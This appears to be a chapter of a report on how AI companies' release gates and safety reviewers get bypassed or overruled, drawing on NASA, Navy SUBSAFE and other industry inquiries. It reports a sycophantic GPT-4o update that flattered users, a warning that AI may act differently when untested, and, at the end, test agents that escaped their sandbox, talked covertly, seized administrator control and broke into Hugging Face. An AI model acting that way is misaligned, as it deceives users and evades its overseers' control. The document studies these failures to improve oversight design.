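Testing time matters because rare faults take many attempts to find. Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one test conversation in 1,000 and a team can check 100 conversations a day. In seven days it checks 700, so its chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰). In four weeks, the chance rises to 94 per cent. Doubling the number of testers would help as much as doubling the time, provided the new testers can start immediately.

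Adding testers speeds up only some parts of a review. When they find a fault, somebody has to work out why it occurred, engineers have to fix it, and the testers have to check the fix. A team that finds a fault on the sixth day of a seven-day review has no time for this and must either ask for a delay or accept the fault. A short timetable can therefore bring the team into conflict with the launch owner over an ordinary test result.

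Compressing the time for testing can lower reviewers' chance of detecting a problem. It is neither a bypass nor an override, because the model still goes through every required step and nobody has to reject a recommendation. A company can legitimately shorten tests by automating them, so the number of days alone doesn't show whether coverage has fallen.

The practice continued after GPT-4o. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its process more efficient. By contrast, it delayed the 2026 release of Astra, partly for extra safety work. The reviews it described in November 2026, before internal use and before release, should also give testers an earlier start.

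### Popularity against testers' doubts

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Sycophancy can be dangerous when a user is angry, deluded or considering something reckless, because the model may encourage them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI explained the decision the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the launch process had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive evaluations and A/B tests, and later called this the wrong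 decision.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that, before the version's release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to validate users. Its sources said that better performance on the product metrics outweighed the team's concerns. OpenAI's own account describes milder doubts, but in both accounts people who tried the model raised a problem and managers launched it anyway. This case is among the best documented because OpenAI admitted the main facts.

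Managers could see the testers' warning and judge it less convincing than the numbers, so nobody had to suppress it. A small experiment can measure quite precisely whether users prefer a new version, but it may miss a serious harm that affects very few of them. If an update harms one user in 10,000, a test on 5,000 people has a 61 per cent chance of including no case at all. Releasing that update to 100 million people would harm about 10,000 of them.

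OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. Under this commitment, a tester's impression could be grounds for blocking a launch rather than only advice. Managers still decide how strong that impression has to be, and OpenAI has not published a list of launches it has blocked on this basis.

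The company also added sycophancy to the evaluations for later launches, which was the easier half of the change because it now knew what to measure. Testers' impressions are most useful for problems that nobody has yet written a test for.

### Changing the rule

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

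Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic kept its safeguards for current models and added regular Risk Reports, so it did not abandon its gate altogether. No reviewer is known to have refused a launch that the change then allowed.

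The company reasons that if rivals don't react, a pause delays the arrival of a dangerous capability by the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A six-month pause would delay the capability by three weeks if the developer had a three-week lead, and by the full six months if it were a year ahead.

This argument is serious, but it has two weaknesses. Rivals might slow down too, or governments might press them to, and an unconditional promise makes either more likely. The company also judges its own lead, so it can keep launching if it concludes that the lead is small. Because the pledge lapses when competitors are close, it offers little protection when the pressure to launch is greatest.

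In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn, including Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark, saw the clause as evidence of a race to the bottom.

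OpenAI isn't known to have invoked the clause. Such an adjustment is more like an exception written in advance than an override. Its weakness is that a competitor's conduct, which OpenAI's reviewers can't control, could lower the standard they apply.

The same update changed two more rules that affect what a reviewer can block. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a medium risk, but it now allowed the release of high-risk models with adequate safeguards. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and monitoring.

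There were reasonable arguments for the second change. One safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to evaluate before deployment and less clear-cut than help with a chemical or biological attack. Companies also need to be able to change their rules to correct early mistakes. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

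Whether a rule change bypasses the gate depends largely on when it is made and who approves it. A change made between launches, with published reasons, lets staff and outsiders object before the new rule affects a model. If managers change a threshold after a model fails to meet it, the effect is the same as an override, but the model is recorded as having passed. Baker and colleagues' argument that a boss can take back a veto also applies to a threshold.

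### Reorganising the reviewers

Management can also change who applies the rules without changing the rules themselves. The most recent example, if a disputed report is correct, is OpenAI disbanding its Preparedness team in the summer of 2026.

The Next Web reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. It also reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left as OpenAI folded safety back into its research organisation in July. OpenAI described the changes as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock-market listing. The Next Web did not ask OpenAI for comment before publishing and later acknowledged that it should have.

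The report is weak evidence that OpenAI tried to weaken a gate. No source identifies a launch that the team had opposed, and OpenAI slowed Astra within weeks of the change. The Next Web itself notes that the order of events doesn't prove a connection. There is good evidence that OpenAI reorganised its risk specialists, but not that it did so to get a model out.

OpenAI had moved safety staff before. In 2024 it redistributed its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term control of very capable AI, and dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Rosie Campbell, a readiness team member who left the company, testified in 2026 that staff could look for other jobs there but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. Neither team ran the release gate, so closing them didn't remove a veto, but it probably left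 fewer people with the time and standing to question a launch.

A reorganisation during a review can do harm even if managers have good reasons for it. The person who knows why an earlier test failed may move to another project, and the new reviewer may not know whom to ask. A launch owner who stays in the same job then knows more about the model's history than anyone reviewing it.

### What staff who review AI products describe

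Two interview studies suggest that these pressures are common in ordinary product work and don't depend on a dishonest executive. Neither study is specifically about frontier models, and both predate most of today's safety frameworks.

Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethical considerations into AI products. The workers struggled to get ethical problems prioritised in companies organised around launches. Their concerns were hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded people for improving metrics. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to learn what product teams were doing.

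The last finding matters for review coverage as well as morale. If reviewers hear about new products through personal contacts, a reorganisation can make them miss a launch even if no one hides it. A formal requirement to register every model would make reviewers less dependent on those contacts.

The study also found that people who raised ethical issues took on considerable personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Reviewers may therefore keep some objections to themselves. The researchers call the gap between company policies and daily practice "decoupling", a term from Meyer and Rowan.

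Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) conducted 26 interviews with industry practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and decisions often made only in response to outside pressure. Some organisations were starting to give responsible AI work more structural support and to look for problems before a product caused harm.

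Interviews like these show how a problem arises better than they show how often it occurs. People who feel ignored may be more willing to take part, and product managers might describe the same disagreements differently. But workers elsewhere described the same difficulty arguing against a launch date or a rising metric, which makes it less likely that the GPT-4o cases were unique to OpenAI.

### What each route implies for a gate's design

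Bypassing a gate and overruling it need different remedies, and each remedy has a limit. A stronger veto would not have prevented the test in India, because the reviewers had no chance to use one.

| Route | Design that would make it harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A partner launches without review | Make approval a condition of the partner's access, and count any test on the public as a release | A partner that already holds the weights may go ahead anyway |
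| Someone declares a model exempt | Let only the reviewers grant exemptions, in writing, after hearing directly from any lawyer cited | Nobody tells the reviewers that the model exists |
| A manager edits the findings | Send the reviewers' original recommendation to the decision-makers with any corrections attached | Reviewers soften the original because they expect a quarrel |
| A deadline squeezes the tests | Agree the tests and minimum time beforehand, and move the date if the model arrives late | The company sets the minimum too low |
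| Product metrics outweigh a warning | Require a written answer to each serious concern before launch, whatever the metrics show | The answer becomes a formality |
| The company changes the rule | Judge a model by the rules in force when its review began, unless the new ones are stricter | Managers change the rules just before the review starts |
| Management moves the reviewers | Keep a named reviewer responsible until each open review ends | The reviewer leaves the company |

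Most of these measures take little time. Sending an original document to a board takes minutes, and so does asking a lawyer to confirm an exemption. A minimum testing period is more of a burden because it can delay safe models too. A company could require it only for models that might cause severe harm and let routine updates go through faster, as long as someone other than the launch owner decides which models need it.

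Exemptions can greatly weaken a gate because exempt models skip its review. Suppose a company launches 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and its gate stops 90 per cent of the dangerous models it reviews. If one of the two is exempt, the gate stops only 45 per cent of the dangerous models. Spot checks of exempt models could catch some of the dangerous ones without a full review of all 20.

Closing one route also makes the others more attractive. If an override needs a board vote but an exemption needs only an email from the chief executive, someone in a hurry will ask for the exemption. A company that tightens its override rules should therefore expect more arguments about what counts as a release, a frontier model or an experiment, and should give its reviewers the final decision on those definitions too.

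## What other industries learned about the power to stop

Hazardous industries gave people the power to stop a launch or a drilling operation long before AI developers did. After some disasters, official investigators questioned the people who had held that power and published their testimony. These inquiries describe what happens inside a review in far more detail than anything AI developers have made public.

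### Challenger: a refusal withdrawn in half an hour

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. Its engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past them. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

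The objection came close to being binding. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart about a minute after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

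Thiokol's managers withdrew the refusal themselves, at the urging of NASA's Marshall centre and, the commission concluded, "to accommodate a major customer". Because NASA never overruled Thiokol, a record of overrides would not have revealed the problem. Willingness to refuse was the link that failed among the five in the earlier formula.

The burden of proof had also been reversed. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, suggested to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that cold seals always fail would have been false. The engineers had signs of a higher risk but no data from a launch that cold. Missing data are a reason to wait when the people who want to launch must prove it is safe, but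 that evening the lack of data counted in favor of launching.

NASA's managers also had serious arguments. Gas had leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F too, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. Hardy remembered a full discussion in which anyone could speak. An agreed temperature limit would have made most of that discussion unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level set in advance so that nobody has to choose one during a panic.

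The officials with the formal power to stop the launch never heard about the dispute. NASA's readiness review had four levels, starting with written certificates from the contractors. In 1985, after a flight damaged a seal, Mulloy placed a constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither the constraint nor the waivers reached the top two levels. Staff had also decided that seal erosion was not an "anomaly", so it didn't trigger the reports an anomaly would have. Late on the night of the dispute, Mulloy phoned the programme manager about the booster recovery ships but didn't mention the seals, because he considered that problem resolved at his own level.

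The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Most people would say the same after such an accident, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have gone ahead. It also found that no system required every level of management to consider waivers.

Near the end of the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly said later that his own managers had never polled him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, and NASA staff told him they would pass on his concerns "in advisory capacity". In the rocket-launch poll described earlier, silence doesn't count as agreement. On the Thiokol call, an engineer who still objected would have had to contradict his own company in front of its customer.

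### Columbia and the power to waive a requirement

The Challenger commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986, but its head did not get direct authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In 1990, congressional auditors objected that NASA's local safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA had still not centralised that funding by 2003.

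In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, it had hit a booster. The review before the next flight accepted that strike by repeating older assessments. Once Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team described that reasoning as "lousy".

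Engineers asked for images of the shuttle Columbia in orbit to check for damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the images that could have shown it. Their best tool was a model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven. The board imagined the difference if a manager had said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed," and concluded that NASA had again reversed the burden of proof.

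When the investigation began, NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The board found little sign of this in practice. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent, and emails in which engineers raised concerns didn't reach the management team.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. Warwick quoted one board member as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and his staff could not have decided that seal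 erosion was normal.

In 2002, a task force had suggested a simpler arrangement in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of three "keys" to the launch certificate, so any of them could stop a launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations. Control over waivers has the advantage of starting earlier. Someone who holds only a final key may find that the programme has already accepted dozens of exceptions, each of which seemed reasonable at the time.

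NASA's first response was partly to get better information. NASA (2004) describes a new Engineering and Safety Center that provided independent tests and reviews across the agency. Those help detect problems, but they don't settle who grants a waiver. NASA later added technical authorities to its project rules, with funding separate from the projects they review, which is closer to what the board had asked for.

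After a dispute over whether NASA should have sent a crew to the International Space Station, Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that "the system did not take care of this problem itself". SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes him as saying that he did not want to depend on managers stepping in a year or 18 months later, when cost and schedule pressures had returned. Managers are usually most careful just after an accident, so that is a poor time to judge whether a new check works.

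### SUBSAFE: options that someone else has accepted

The US Navy changed its rules after the submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that this did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one of them failed and flooded the engine room. These details come from *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), his testimony to Congress.

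Within two months, the Navy had created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. It splits the work between three independent offices:

| Office | Main job | Part in certification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | Sets the requirements and approves any departure from them | Must agree; can stop the process |
| Programme manager | Manages cost, schedule and performance, and must comply with the requirements | Presents the evidence that the submarine is ready |
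| Safety and quality assurance office | Audits the shipyards, contractors and headquarters | Must agree; can stop the process |

The programme manager makes the case for certification to a senior official, with the other two offices present. Any of the three can halt the process until someone resolves the problem. The official must discuss dissenting opinions before giving approval.

Programme managers still have choices. NAVSEA (2012), the command responsible for the Navy's ships, describes the technical authority as offering "a range of technically acceptable alternatives", and Lloyd (2021) also lists providing feasible options among its duties. A manager who is short of time can pick the fastest acceptable repair, but can't choose an unacceptable one, because only the technical authority can approve a departure from the requirements. This partly answers the complaint that safety reviewers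 don't understand the consequences of delay, because the manager, who knows the schedule, chooses among the options the reviewers have judged safe enough.

A submarine stays uncertified, however good the work on it was, until staff produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and test results. After Thresher sank, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive until each had passed a new check. A restricted submarine could still go to sea, much as an AI developer can offer a model to a few customers with its riskiest functions switched off.

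Many of the designers and senior managers also go aboard for each submarine's sea trials. In the earlier formula for the holding threshold, this puts their share of the harm from a bad decision near its maximum. No AI developer can take on a comparable share of a risk that falls mostly on strangers.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, but it lost only one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. NAVSEA has since repeated that no certified submarine has ever been lost. A drop that large is very unlikely to be luck. But submarine design and training also changed a great deal over that period, so we can't credit SUBSAFE with all of the improvement. The Navy also thinks certification would not have saved the Scorpion.

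SUBSAFE also weakened for a while. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found complacency after years of success and a tendency to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had just set up the safety and quality assurance office as an independent body, and the office's audits helped reveal the problem. Staff now attend yearly training where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

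NASA knew about this model before it lost Columbia. In December 2002, less than a month before the shuttle's final launch, a joint study, NASA (2002), listed the Navy's separate organisation for checking compliance among the practices NASA might adopt.

### Deepwater Horizon: a right that nobody used

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how any worker on a Toyota production line can pull the "andon cord" and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Offshore drilling companies adopted a similar rule, called stop-work authority. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority on 20 April 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out and killed eleven of them.

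That evening, the crew had run a test to see whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They reduced the pressure in the well, and it rose again more than once, a sign that the well was leaking. The crew accepted a harmless explanation for the reading, tried the test on a different pipe, saw no flow there and carried on. The presidential commission on the spill later found that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running the test or interpreting it. Federal investigators counted the crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes.

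Protection from punishment could not have solved this by itself, because a worker has no reason to use stop-work authority after a test that everyone senior regards as a pass. The andon cord suits a factory, where faults are common, workers can see them and a stop may last only minutes. A drilling crew may never have seen a blowout, and stopping can take days of expensive rig time. When everyone has the right to stop work, each person can also easily assume that someone better informed would have used it.

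A written limit would have helped more. If the rules had required work to stop after any unexplained rise in pressure until an engineer on shore had reviewed it, the crew would not have needed to agree on what the reading meant. The right to stop work is still useful for dangers nobody foresaw, but it is a poor replacement for a required stop at a known danger.

### Boeing's delegates and the banks' model reviewers

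The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf. This saves public money and uses people who know the aircraft, but it also means that the manufacturer pays the people who check its work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had not passed safety concerns to the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. Requiring a second sign-off gives little protection if the company employs one of the signatories and can persuade the other's managers to overrule them.

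In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. The regulators said that this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Boeing's delegates were competent, but they had less incentive to object because they worked for the company they were checking. The Thiokol engineers had competence and an incentive to speak, but they lost their influence once their managers began to confer.

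Effective challenge is broader than halt authority. A reviewer can meet the standard by getting a model corrected or its use restricted, without blocking it. For most models this is probably the better outcome. But if the owner refuses to make the change, the reviewer needs either a veto or a superior who will insist on it.

### What recurs

Four arrangements separate the Navy's programme from the two shuttle launches.

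| | Challenger | Columbia | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the people raising concerns | A contractor that depended on NASA's business | Largely the shuttle programme | The Navy, through offices separate from the programme manager |
| Who could waive a requirement | The manager of the booster project | The shuttle programme | A technical authority outside the programme |
| What someone had to prove | That the launch was unsafe | That the foam had done serious damage | That the submarine met the requirements |
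| What an objector could do | Argue, until managers took over | Raise it locally, with little access to the decision-makers | Stop certification until someone resolved the issue |

An AI company can't make its reviewers' budget fully independent, because all its money comes from the same place. But its board could set that budget each year, so that a launch owner who resented a refusal couldn't cut the reviewers' staff. Length of service also matters. The director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and can expect to outlast many of the people who want a quick decision. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so they don't have that security.

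Waivers would be a bigger change for AI developers. At OpenAI, the chief executive holds both the programme manager's power and the technical authority's. If the company followed the Navy, reviewers would give the chief executive a list of acceptable options. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the options might be a launch without those abilities, a launch to 50 vetted customers, or a six-week delay for better safeguards. The chief executive could choose any of these for commercial reasons but could not add an option to the list.

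Objectors need protection from the people whose work they delay, but a company also has to avoid rewarding them for refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by how people made it, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by its outcome. This test would also protect a reviewer who held up a launch over a danger that turned out not to exist.

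These cases don't prove that the four arrangements prevent disasters. Investigators study accidents but rarely the launches that went well under the same rules. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia, with safety offices that its critics had already called too dependent. The Columbia board also picked its good examples because they had succeeded. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches with its involvement failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, but the two groups may have had different rockets and budgets. The argument for the four arrangements rests more on the testimony, in which the same weaknesses appear at NASA 17 years apart.

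### Where the comparison with AI fails

SUBSAFE covers only whether a submarine keeps water out and can get back to the surface, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. An auditor can compare the record of a weld with a written requirement and say whether it passes. AI developers have few agreed requirements of that kind. Specialists still disagree about how much help a model must give before it makes a biological attack meaningfully easier, and about which test would show it.

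An independent technical authority for AI would therefore have to write many of its standards while judging models against them. This would give it wide discretion, and some of its refusals would be mistakes. The Navy faced a milder version of this problem and changed its safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. But it was refining established engineering and could learn a lot about a pipe joint by testing it until it broke.

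Delays also matter more for an AI model than for a submarine. A submarine serves for decades, so two extra months of checks make little difference to its useful life. If a competitor will overtake an AI model after six months, the same delay uses up a third of the time it would have led. An AI developer can also lose customers to a rival that skips its inspections, while the Navy can't. In this respect the developer is more like Thiokol, which had a powerful customer to please.

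A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy could point to 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, but even if each flight had carried a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 62 per cent (0.98²⁴). An AI company can infer even less from 24 uneventful launches, because each model differs from the last and is usually more capable, whereas the shuttle used much the same design each time.

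Unlike a rubber seal, a released model's safeguards face attackers who study them and look for ways round them, so a defence that passed in March may fail in June without any change to the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also report a warning from a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly that today's safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. Passing a test would then be weaker evidence than it is for a seal, since the system could behave differently when nobody was testing it.

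The lessons about budgets and waivers mostly apply despite these differences, because a company doesn't need a mature science to decide who pays its reviewers or who can excuse a failed test. Requiring proof before launch is harder to copy. If a company required proof that a model could never cause serious harm, it would never launch a powerful model, and managers would soon find a way around the rule. The Navy asks for "maximum reasonable assurance" and specifies in advance what evidence will count. A developer could do the same by agreeing with its reviewers, before testing starts, which results it needs and what happens if they are missing or unclear.

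## Making a halt take effect inside the company

After a refusal, someone in the company usually still has the technical means to launch the model. At Birch, the invented company, the launch owner could not launch without a credential that the reviewers held. A real company can build the same protection into its deployment pipeline, the software that moves a model from storage to the servers that handle customer requests.

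### A release system that waits for approval

In a default-open pipeline, the launch owner sets a date and the software launches the model when that date arrives. Engineers can make the pipeline default-closed by requiring a recorded approval before the software can launch the model. Reviewers can then stop a launch by withholding approval, without having to persuade anyone or get a message through in time. An absent reviewer also holds up the launch, so the company needs deputies who can approve.

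The launch owner must not be able to create the approval. People often have more access to software than the company's rules imply. If the launch owner's engineers maintain the pipeline, they can delete the check or give themselves the reviewers' role. A separate team should therefore maintain the check, and any change to it should require the reviewers' agreement. Some engineers will still need emergency access to repair the pipeline, but the system can alert the reviewers and the board committee whenever someone uses it.

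An approval also has to identify exactly what the reviewers approved. Engineers can store a hash of the model with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the model's weights change. *AGO AI Quality Gate* describes storing hashes of the test data and settings behind each decision. If the launch team retrains a model after the review, its hash no longer matches the stored one and the approval lapses.

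The fingerprint should cover the model's instructions and surrounding software as well as its weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to try to break into computing infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when engineers added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Reviewers who approve a model with those protections have learned little about how it behaves without them, so removing them should cancel the approval too.

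Strict matching can be slow. If a team makes 20 small changes in the last month before launch and each full review takes two days, the reviews would take 40 days. Reviewers could let a short automated test renew the approval for minor changes, as long as they decide which changes are minor. Withdrawing a model, or going back to an approved version, should never have to wait for approval.

### How one setting turns a stop into a recommendation

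The release system also needs a rule for turning test results into a decision. *AGO AI Quality Gate* gives one in full. A settings file holds the mode of each measurement ("observe", "review" or "block", as described earlier), and the software uses these modes to classify each test case:

- **Block**, if a failed measurement has the mode "block" or appears on a fixed list of critical failures.
- **Manual review**, if any other measurement failed, leaving aside those set to "observe".
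- **Promote**, if no failures remain.
- **Not evaluable**, if the case produced no measurements at all.

If any case is blocked, the release is blocked. If no case is blocked and none has any measurements, the whole release is "not evaluable". Otherwise, the release goes to a person if at least one case needs review or has no measurements.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests an assistant on 200 questions. The assistant passes every check on 199, but its answer to the other fails a check for dangerous advice. The company's pipeline ships a release marked "promote", ships one marked "manual review" if the product manager signs, and does not ship one marked "block".

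| Mode of the dangerous-advice check | Result for that answer | Result for the release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | Block | The release doesn't ship |
| Review | Manual review | Manual review | The product manager decides |
| Observe | Promote | Promote | The release ships, with the failure in the report |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Someone can turn a stop into a recommendation by editing one word in the settings file, without changing the test or its pass mark.

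The system has a critical list of failures, such as leaked personal data or exposed passwords, that block a release even if someone has set the relevant measurement to "observe". The system also keeps every version of the settings, so an auditor can find out which ones produced a decision. A frontier developer could put its tests for mass-casualty weapons on a similar list and let only the reviewers change it.

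Moving a measurement from "block" to "review" can be reasonable, because some of the system's measurements come from another AI model acting as a judge, which may be unreliable. The designers tested two judges on the same 1,200 examples to see how well they could find answers that the source documents didn't support. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cheaper judge scored 0.603, although its explanations looked plausible and its output contained no formatting errors. The stronger judge scored 0.783 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the dataset. The designers therefore start such measurements in "review" and let them block only after people have checked the judge against human labels, using at least 100 cases for a serious decision. If the company switches to a different judge, that check no longer applies.

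The designers also simulated a comparison between a new version and its predecessor. When the new version was truly five percentage points worse and the test had 200 cases, the stricter of their two settings promoted it 22 per cent of the time, blocked it 36 per cent and sent it to manual review 42 per cent. If reviewers approved everything, 64 per cent of the worse versions would ship, compared with 22 per cent if they held everything. Holding everything would also delay 24 per cent of versions that were no worse than before. Much of the protection therefore depends on who does the reviews and whether that person wants the launch.

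### Settling the rules before the results arrive

At Birch, setting the limit before testing avoided an argument about a bad result. Setting the criteria early also stops the launch team from looking for a favourable way to score the test. If an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing under each of five defensible scoring methods, and the results are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing under at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Real scoring methods overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still above 20 per cent.

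If a launch team finds a fault in a test partway through, it should discard the results and repeat the whole test. Dropping only the items that look wrong makes it easy to drop the ones the model failed. *AGO AI Quality Gate* describes a full run that was abandoned, and its partial results discarded, after duplicate labels were found in the data.

A company may still want to allow overrides, since reviewers can be wrong. Whoever overrules them should sign a written explanation before the launch, and the board committee should receive it the same day with the reviewers' reply. Alder's chief executive, for example, could have written that the model would launch despite 14 successful attacks in 50 attempts because a fix was nearly ready. The override could expire after ten days, and the pipeline would then withdraw the model unless a repeat test had found no more than two successful attacks.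 If the pipeline accepts only an approval or a signed override, the company will also have a complete list of its overrides.

An appeal to the board committee needs a deadline, as the panel's own review does, and the model should stay unreleased until the committee decides. Emergencies need much shorter limits. Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious safety alerts is a false alarm. Doubt is enough for a pause under this rule, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready.

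An engineer who stops a large training run may waste a lot of computing, and everybody will know who did it. But letting a dangerous run continue often raises no questions, because most such decisions turn out fine. A company that wants people to use their authority should review a sample of decisions to stop and to continue. It should also keep managers from influencing the pay or promotion of people who interrupted their work, much as factories protect workers who pull the andon cord.

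Staff objections can influence launch decisions at OpenAI. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". However, management agreed to wait, as it had when GPT-6 Astra was delayed in August.

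### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents that could take many actions on their own, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

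OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the attack. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software service, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking evaluation and found that agents were using the service to communicate | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
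| 5–6 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, cut off the agents' access and repaired it |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses had been fixed | The hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

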